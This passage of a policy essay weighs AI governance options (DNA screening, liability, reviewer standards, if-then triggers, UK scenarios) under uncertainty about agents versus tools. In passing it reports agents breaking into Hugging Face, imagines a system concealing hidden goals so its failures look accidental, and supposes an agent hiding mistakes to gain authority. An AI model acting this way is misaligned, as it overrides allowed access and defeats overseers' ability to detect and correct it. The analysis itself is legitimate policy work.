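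Military competition is an obvious reason to resist limiting AI to tools. A commenter on Bengio's interview compared an army whose AI answers questions about where to aim with one whose AI shoots, and expected the second to have the advantage. This is Gwern's economic argument applied to war, where being slower can get people killed, so few armies will want to keep a person in the decision unless their enemies do too.

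*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that countries might still agree because each may benefit if its adversaries' weapons stay under human control. A person can hesitate or show mercy. Verification would be hard because the same drone could wait for approval during an inspection and attack without it the next day. Inspectors would need access to the drone's software and records of its use, which armies rarely share with rivals.

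A treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover a military that used AI only as a tool, such as to recommend targets to an officer. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day may exercise very little judgment over each one. A better treaty would require militaries to give officers enough time and information to reject a target, and not to punish them for lawful refusals. Other measures would still be needed, because rules for war wouldn't necessarily stop a government from using similar tools to police its own citizens.

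### What each policy is worth

| Policy | If systems are tools | If systems are agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and staged access | Useful, but can't undo an answer | Useful, and can also block actions | Robust |
| Customer checks | Useful for dangerous subjects | Useful, and can limit the number of agents | Robust |
| DNA synthesis screening | Useful | Useful | Robust |
| Faster patching | Useful | Urgent, because attacks multiply | Robust, worth more for agents |
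| Limits on the most dangerous downloadable models | Delay dangerous advice | Delay dangerous advice and cheap labour | Robust if defenders use the delay |
| Agent traceability | No use | Helps investigators, but criminals will avoid it | Reverses |
| Transparency about internal use | Often the only evidence of abuse | Essential where agents replace staff | Robust |
| Duty to refuse illegal orders | Modest use, since people can refuse | Essential in armies and police forces | Changes in value |
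| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No use | Useful if countries can verify it | Reverses |

DNA synthesis screening is the clearest example of a policy that doesn't depend on autonomy. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the buyer. These checks apply equally whether a person placed the order on a tool's advice or an agent placed it directly. The biology trial didn't test how well screening works, because the researchers supplied the materials. Buyers can go to whichever supplier screens least carefully, so a legal requirement is better than a voluntary one.

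Traceability is limited because criminals won't give their agents identifiers. CyberScoop reports that hackers increasingly create new software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its methods. Investigators will often have to rely on records kept by the companies that sell access to models or rent out computing power, but those records don't exist if the attacker runs a downloaded model on his own machine.

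Customer checks don't cover internal users, so AI companies and governments should disclose who may use their most capable systems, for what purposes and with which safeguards switched off. If the details are secret, they could be shared with outside evaluators or a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition. When the system is a tool, a log of the questions people ask it may be the only early sign of abuse. For example, if a minister asks how to stop a court from meeting, there is no other evidence until somebody acts on the answer.

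### Who decides who gets access?

Critics can fairly object that access limits concentrate power. Somebody has to decide who may use a restricted model, and the US government already helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier. A foreign electricity company might lose access because of a trade dispute unrelated to security. If officials exempt themselves from the limits, they gain an advantage over the journalists, judges and opposition parties who are supposed to restrain them.

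The danger of limiting access to AI depends mostly on which abilities are limited. A government gains much more political power by reserving the best general AI adviser for its ministries than by denying strangers help with pathogens, which an opposition party doesn't need to win an election. Restrictions should therefore apply to particular dangerous abilities, with published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date. Anthropic's broadest tier is a partial step in this direction, since it admits small hospitals and individual researchers.

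It is harder to decide who should have access to the most powerful general systems. Bengio wants a coalition of countries to share control, because a single company or government could abuse it and a varied group is less vulnerable to one bad member. But spreading copies makes theft more likely. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of having its copy stolen each year, the chance that at least one copy is stolen that year rises from 1% with one holder to almost 10% with ten.

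Countries can share control of a model without each having a copy. The model could stay in one well-protected data centre, and several governments or institutions would have to approve its most dangerous uses and any change to its safeguards. For ordinary advice, parliaments, courts and opposition parties could use the same model as the executive, through accounts whose questions the executive can't read. The host country could still seize the data centre by force, so the other participants would need a way to disable the model before that happened.

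## How to choose policies before knowing which kind of system comes first

Legislatures have to choose some AI policies before anyone knows whether the first transformative systems will be tools or agents. Waiting is risky, because a law can take years to pass and longer to put into practice. A short calculation can show how confident a legislature would need to be in either outcome for one policy to be a better choice than another.

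Let *p* be the probability that agents come first. If a policy is worth *A* with agents and *T* with tools, its expected value is

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*T*

Suppose a legislature gives three policies the illustrative scores below. Higher is better, and a negative score means the policy does more harm than good.

| Policy | Agents first | Tools first | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liability for autonomous acts | 8 | −1 | 9*p* − 1 |
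| Standards for human reviewers | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4*p* |
| DNA synthesis screening | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Liability scores −1 with tools because companies might make employees approve everything just to escape it.

Liability and reviewer standards are equally good when 9*p* − 1 = 5 − 4*p*, or *p* = 0.46. Liability overtakes screening at *p* = 0.67. Screening is never worse than reviewer standards, and the two are equal only if agents have no chance of coming first.

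The legislature therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*. If it can adopt only one policy, it has to decide whether agents have more than a two-in-three chance of coming first. If it can adopt two, one should always be screening, and the choice between liability and reviewer standards for the other depends on whether *p* is above or below 0.46.

It can also use different values of *p* for different fields. Software engineers already hand a lot of work to agents, while AI in medicine still mostly advises, so a health ministry might reasonably use a lower value than a cybersecurity agency.

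### What the average hides

Screening does well because it scores 5 whatever the value of *p*, but it protects against only one kind of danger. It would do nothing about an agent that breaks into a hospital's network, or a government that uses AI to track its opponents. A legislature that chose only robust policies could protect people well against some harms and leave them exposed to others. It should first make sure that its policies cover every major harm, then use the calculation to choose between policies that address the same harm.

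The scores also treat each policy separately. If liability already gives a hospital's supplier a strong reason to prevent errors, reviewer standards will add less than they would alone.

Each score applies to a policy as drafted. If the liability law covered harmful advice as well as harmful actions, its score with tools might rise from −1 to 2. It would then overtake reviewer standards at *p* = 0.30 and screening at *p* = 0.50. The redrafted law is better whatever *p* is, so a committee may gain more from an afternoon of redrafting than from another debate about which systems will come first.

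### When a policy changes the odds

The calculation so far assumes that the legislature can't influence *p*. But a law that makes developers liable for what their agents do also makes agents more expensive, so companies may build fewer of them. If the original liability law lowered *p* from 0.6 to 0.5, its value under the formula would fall from 4.4 to 3.5, even if discouraging agents was one of the law's purposes.

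The missing part is how good each future would be overall. Suppose the legislature thinks a future that starts with tools is 20 points better than one that starts with agents. Lowering *p* by 0.1 is then worth 2 points, and the law's total value is 5.5. If the legislature instead thinks the future that starts with agents is 20 points better, perhaps because agents would find cures sooner, the total is only 1.5. Two parties could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about the law's value because they disagree about which future is better.

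### Tools for two years, then agents

Knowing which kind of system comes first isn't very useful if the other kind follows soon after. Suppose tools dominate for two years and agents for the next eight. If the scores cover ten years and benefits build up evenly, liability is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 8 = 6.2, which beats screening even though tools came first. For a long-lasting law, *p* should therefore be the share of its lifetime in which the legislature expects agents to dominate.

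The legislature also has to consider how long each measure takes. If a liability law takes three years and agents arrive two years after tools, agents will operate for a year without the law unless work on it starts before the tools arrive. A hospital regulator might introduce reviewer standards within months, so they would be in place for most of the period when they are useful. So it can make sense to start work on the liability law before the reviewer standards, even though the law will be finished later.

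Timetables can also become outdated quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's data that prediction loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the new rate, a regulator has less than eight months before loss falls by another 0.1, instead of four and a half years. Prediction loss doesn't measure autonomy, but a regulator that plans around any steady trend in AI could find its timetable outdated in the same way.

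Some preparation is worth doing even if nobody ends up using it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone can sign the statement without wanting a slowdown now. But if governments wait until they need a slowdown to work out how to check compliance, they will probably be too late.

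### Decisions that nobody can reverse

CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, includes a story about a fictional company, OmniAI, that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download but holds back the software that turns it into a reliable agent. Volunteers soon write their own. Then a research group finds a way to remove the model's safeguards without making it less capable. Hackers use the result to attack shops and local governments, and by then the company can't recall the downloaded copies.

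A regulator deciding whether to approve such a release should give extra weight to its permanence. Suppose the release is worth 4 points if people use the model only as a tool and −6 if they turn it into an agent, which has a 30% chance of happening. Approving it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6, or 1, so approval looks worthwhile. But if waiting a year would lose 1 point and reveal which outcome to expect, the regulator could then approve the release only if it was safe. Waiting would have an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 1, or 1.8. If the regulator would learn nothing during the year, waiting would only lose a point.

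Failing to act can also be hard to reverse. If a hospital dismisses its experienced doctors because agents do their work, it can't return to using AI as an adviser until it finds or trains replacements. A statute is easier to undo, especially if it has an expiry date.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a particular kind of system arrives. Karnofsky (2024), who helped develop this approach, describes it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are ready.

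Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from it, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. He thinks these requirements could appeal to people who expect the capability soon and to people who doubt it will ever arrive, because the doubters would expect them to require little more than testing. People who disagree about *p* could accept a trigger for the same reason.

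A policy that takes effect when AI systems become autonomous enough needs a measure of autonomy, a threshold, and an independent party to do the measuring. For example, developer liability for autonomous acts could begin in health care once AI systems place 5% of hospital drug orders without a person approving each one. A regulator could get that figure from hospital logs. That threshold would not work for controlling an AI company's internal agents, which might be dangerous before any hospital used them. Controls on those agents would have to depend on what a model can do in tests.

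Triggers are most useful when the legislature thinks it probably won't need the rule. If the liability law takes effect only when agents arrive, it does no harm in the tool case, so it scores 8 with agents and 0 with tools. But the trigger may fail. If it works in time with probability *q* and never goes off by mistake, the law is worth 8*pq*. When *p* is 0.3, this beats passing the law outright as long as *q* is above 71%. When *p* is 0.8, *q* has to be above 97%, and few measurements of AI are that reliable, so a legislature that is fairly sure agents are coming should pass the law outright.

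Karnofsky acknowledges that a test can miss a capability that would appear with better prompts, more training or extra software, so he recommends a buffer that makes the protections compulsory as a model approaches the dangerous level. However, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. A ranking is enough for a simple trigger, since the rule could apply to any model that outperforms a named older one. Setting a buffer is much harder because it requires measuring how far a model is from the dangerous level.

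Good measurements are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. A government can afford that, but by the time the specialists have finished, the tasks may be easy for the newest models.

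Developers may also try to stay below the trigger. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support OpenAI's idea of limits based on prediction but warn that companies could game them. For example, they note that a model that never used the letter "Z" could be extremely capable, yet it would predict ordinary text less well and so look weaker than it was. They still consider a concrete number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument for a model's safety.

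A vague trigger is even easier to avoid. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines conditions that someone might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development, one of which was that AI showed "some degree of agentic capabilities". AI met that condition long ago. Altman and Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI, calls for safeguards before each step up in capability and may have the same weakness. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since Altman and Brockman present it as a starting point, but until someone specifies the thresholds, a company can always say it hasn't reached one. A statute could avoid the problem by setting a numerical threshold and making the rule start automatically unless the legislature votes to stop it.

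Without an agreed trigger, an accident may serve as one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An accident is easier to recognise than a test score, but a policy that waits for one doesn't protect the first victim.

Triggers can also loosen controls as well as tighten them. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a rule that gives an AI system less authority when its behaviour gets worse and more when the evidence of its reliability improves. In the simulation, where the researchers control how reliable the AI is, the rule can respond sensibly. A real regulator would have to judge reliability from records, and an agent that had learned to hide its mistakes could gain more authority than its reliability justified.

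### One policy in three British scenarios

The British government already tests policies without estimating *p*. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures and deliberately gives no likelihoods. It treats uncertainty about AI's future as something that more data or calculation can't resolve. Officials test a policy against each scenario, note where it fails, and look for changes that would help in several of them.

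Three of the scenarios involve very advanced AI. The figures below are the report's scores from 1 to 5.

| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| People's role | Review most work and set strategy | Approve major decisions, but overrule AI less and less | Sign off on advice they can barely follow |

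The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, and in both, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In Augmented Growth, the law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved. In Transformation Economy, AI workers are so much cheaper than people that companies hand over whole projects to them. The comparison supports the view that a system's autonomy depends heavily on how people use it. Neither scenario is a world of tools, though, because people direct teams of agents even in Augmented Growth.

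The Department of Health and Social Care has used these three scenarios to test its plans. It assumed advanced AI would exist and asked how the health system would use and govern it. The same scenarios can test a law on human reviewers. Such a law might require a qualified doctor to review every serious treatment decision, guarantee her enough time, and require the hospital to plant occasional errors to measure how many she catches.

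In Augmented Growth, the law works well. Hospitals already employ reviewers, and AI is reliable enough that a doctor can concentrate on the difficult cases. The main threat is that many workers lose their skills and struggle when the AI fails. The planted errors would reveal some of this decline, and the hospital could respond by having doctors regularly diagnose patients without AI. In the illustrative table, reviewer standards score only 1 point with agents, which looks too low here because this policy depends less on whether the system is an agent than on whether people can still judge its work.

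In Transformation Economy, the law becomes expensive as reviewers become scarce. Companies in many fields stop hiring beginners, so fewer people gain the experience to replace retiring experts. Competition also pushes businesses to accept legal risks, and some hospitals might treat fines as a cost of using AI. The government could keep the law useful by paying for training posts and limiting the law to decisions that are hard to reverse. It would also need strict permissions and logs for the decisions that nobody reviews.

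The law would be much less effective in Take-Off, where the leading system has picked up hidden goals in training and conceals them well enough that its failures look like isolated faults. A doctor might catch every planted error and still miss a harmful recommendation that the system had designed to look reasonable, so a high detection rate would give the hospital a false sense of safety. The United States also controls the most advanced systems, and Britain gets only limited access several months later, so a British hospital law would do little to control them. Outside evaluation and limits on access to critical systems would be more useful, but governments would have to arrange them before the system gained influence.

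*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) uses a similar method to find the point at which a written rule fails. It keeps the rest of a case fixed and increases the AI's role in stages. A person first keeps real control, then hands over a limited task and reviews the result, and finally gives the AI standing authority with little review. The doctor law can still work under limited delegation, but it probably fails once the AI has standing authority.

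The British scenarios leave out UK government action so that officials can test different policies against them. This makes the policies easier to compare, but a strict review law might itself keep Britain closer to Augmented Growth. The Government Office for Science therefore tells officials to ask whether a proposal makes a particular scenario more likely. It also warns that the conditions that keep people involved may not last. Both Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin in 2029, so a policy that relies on careful human review could work well for only a few years.

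### Choosing without invented numbers

One objection to the calculation is that nobody knows its inputs. The score of 8 for liability isn't based on data, and *p* isn't much better supported. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considers the evidence too weak to rule out any of its scenarios for 2030, which range from a plateau in AI progress to an acceleration. A minister who already wants a policy can choose numbers that favour it.

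This objection is right about the scores, but some conclusions depend on them much less than others. If liability scored 4 instead of 8 with agents, it wouldn't overtake screening even if agents were certain to come first. But screening would remain at least as good as reviewer standards under any scores that ranked it at least as high in both cases, and people can often agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact scores.

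The legislature can avoid estimating *p* by ranking policies by their worst case. It can also compare them by regret, meaning how far each policy could fall short of the best option available. If agents come first, the best option scores 8 and screening scores 5, so choosing screening would mean a regret of 3 points.

| Policy | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | 5 | 3 |
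| Standards for human reviewers | 1 | 7 |
| Developer liability for autonomous acts | −1 | 6 |

Screening ranks first under both methods. Reviewer standards come second in the worst-case ranking because they never do harm, while liability comes second in the regret ranking because going without it would be so damaging if agents arrived.

A drawback of worst-case ranking is that it ignores probability. It would put liability last even if agents had a 99% chance of coming first, which would give liability an expected value of 7.9. If the worst case is as bad as Take-Off, this method could also lead a government to neglect ordinary accidents to prepare for one extreme scenario. It works best for decisions that could cause permanent or very large harm, such as releasing a dangerous model.

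*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, a method that tests a policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Planners then choose warning signs to watch for and commit in advance to how they will respond. This is meant to avoid both gridlock, when people can't agree on a forecast, and overconfidence, when they agree on one that proves wrong. Somebody still has to judge which futures are plausible and what counts as failure. But the method lets a legislature that will never agree on *p* fund DNA screening now and debate the narrower question of whether an unnecessary liability law would be worse than having none when agents arrive.
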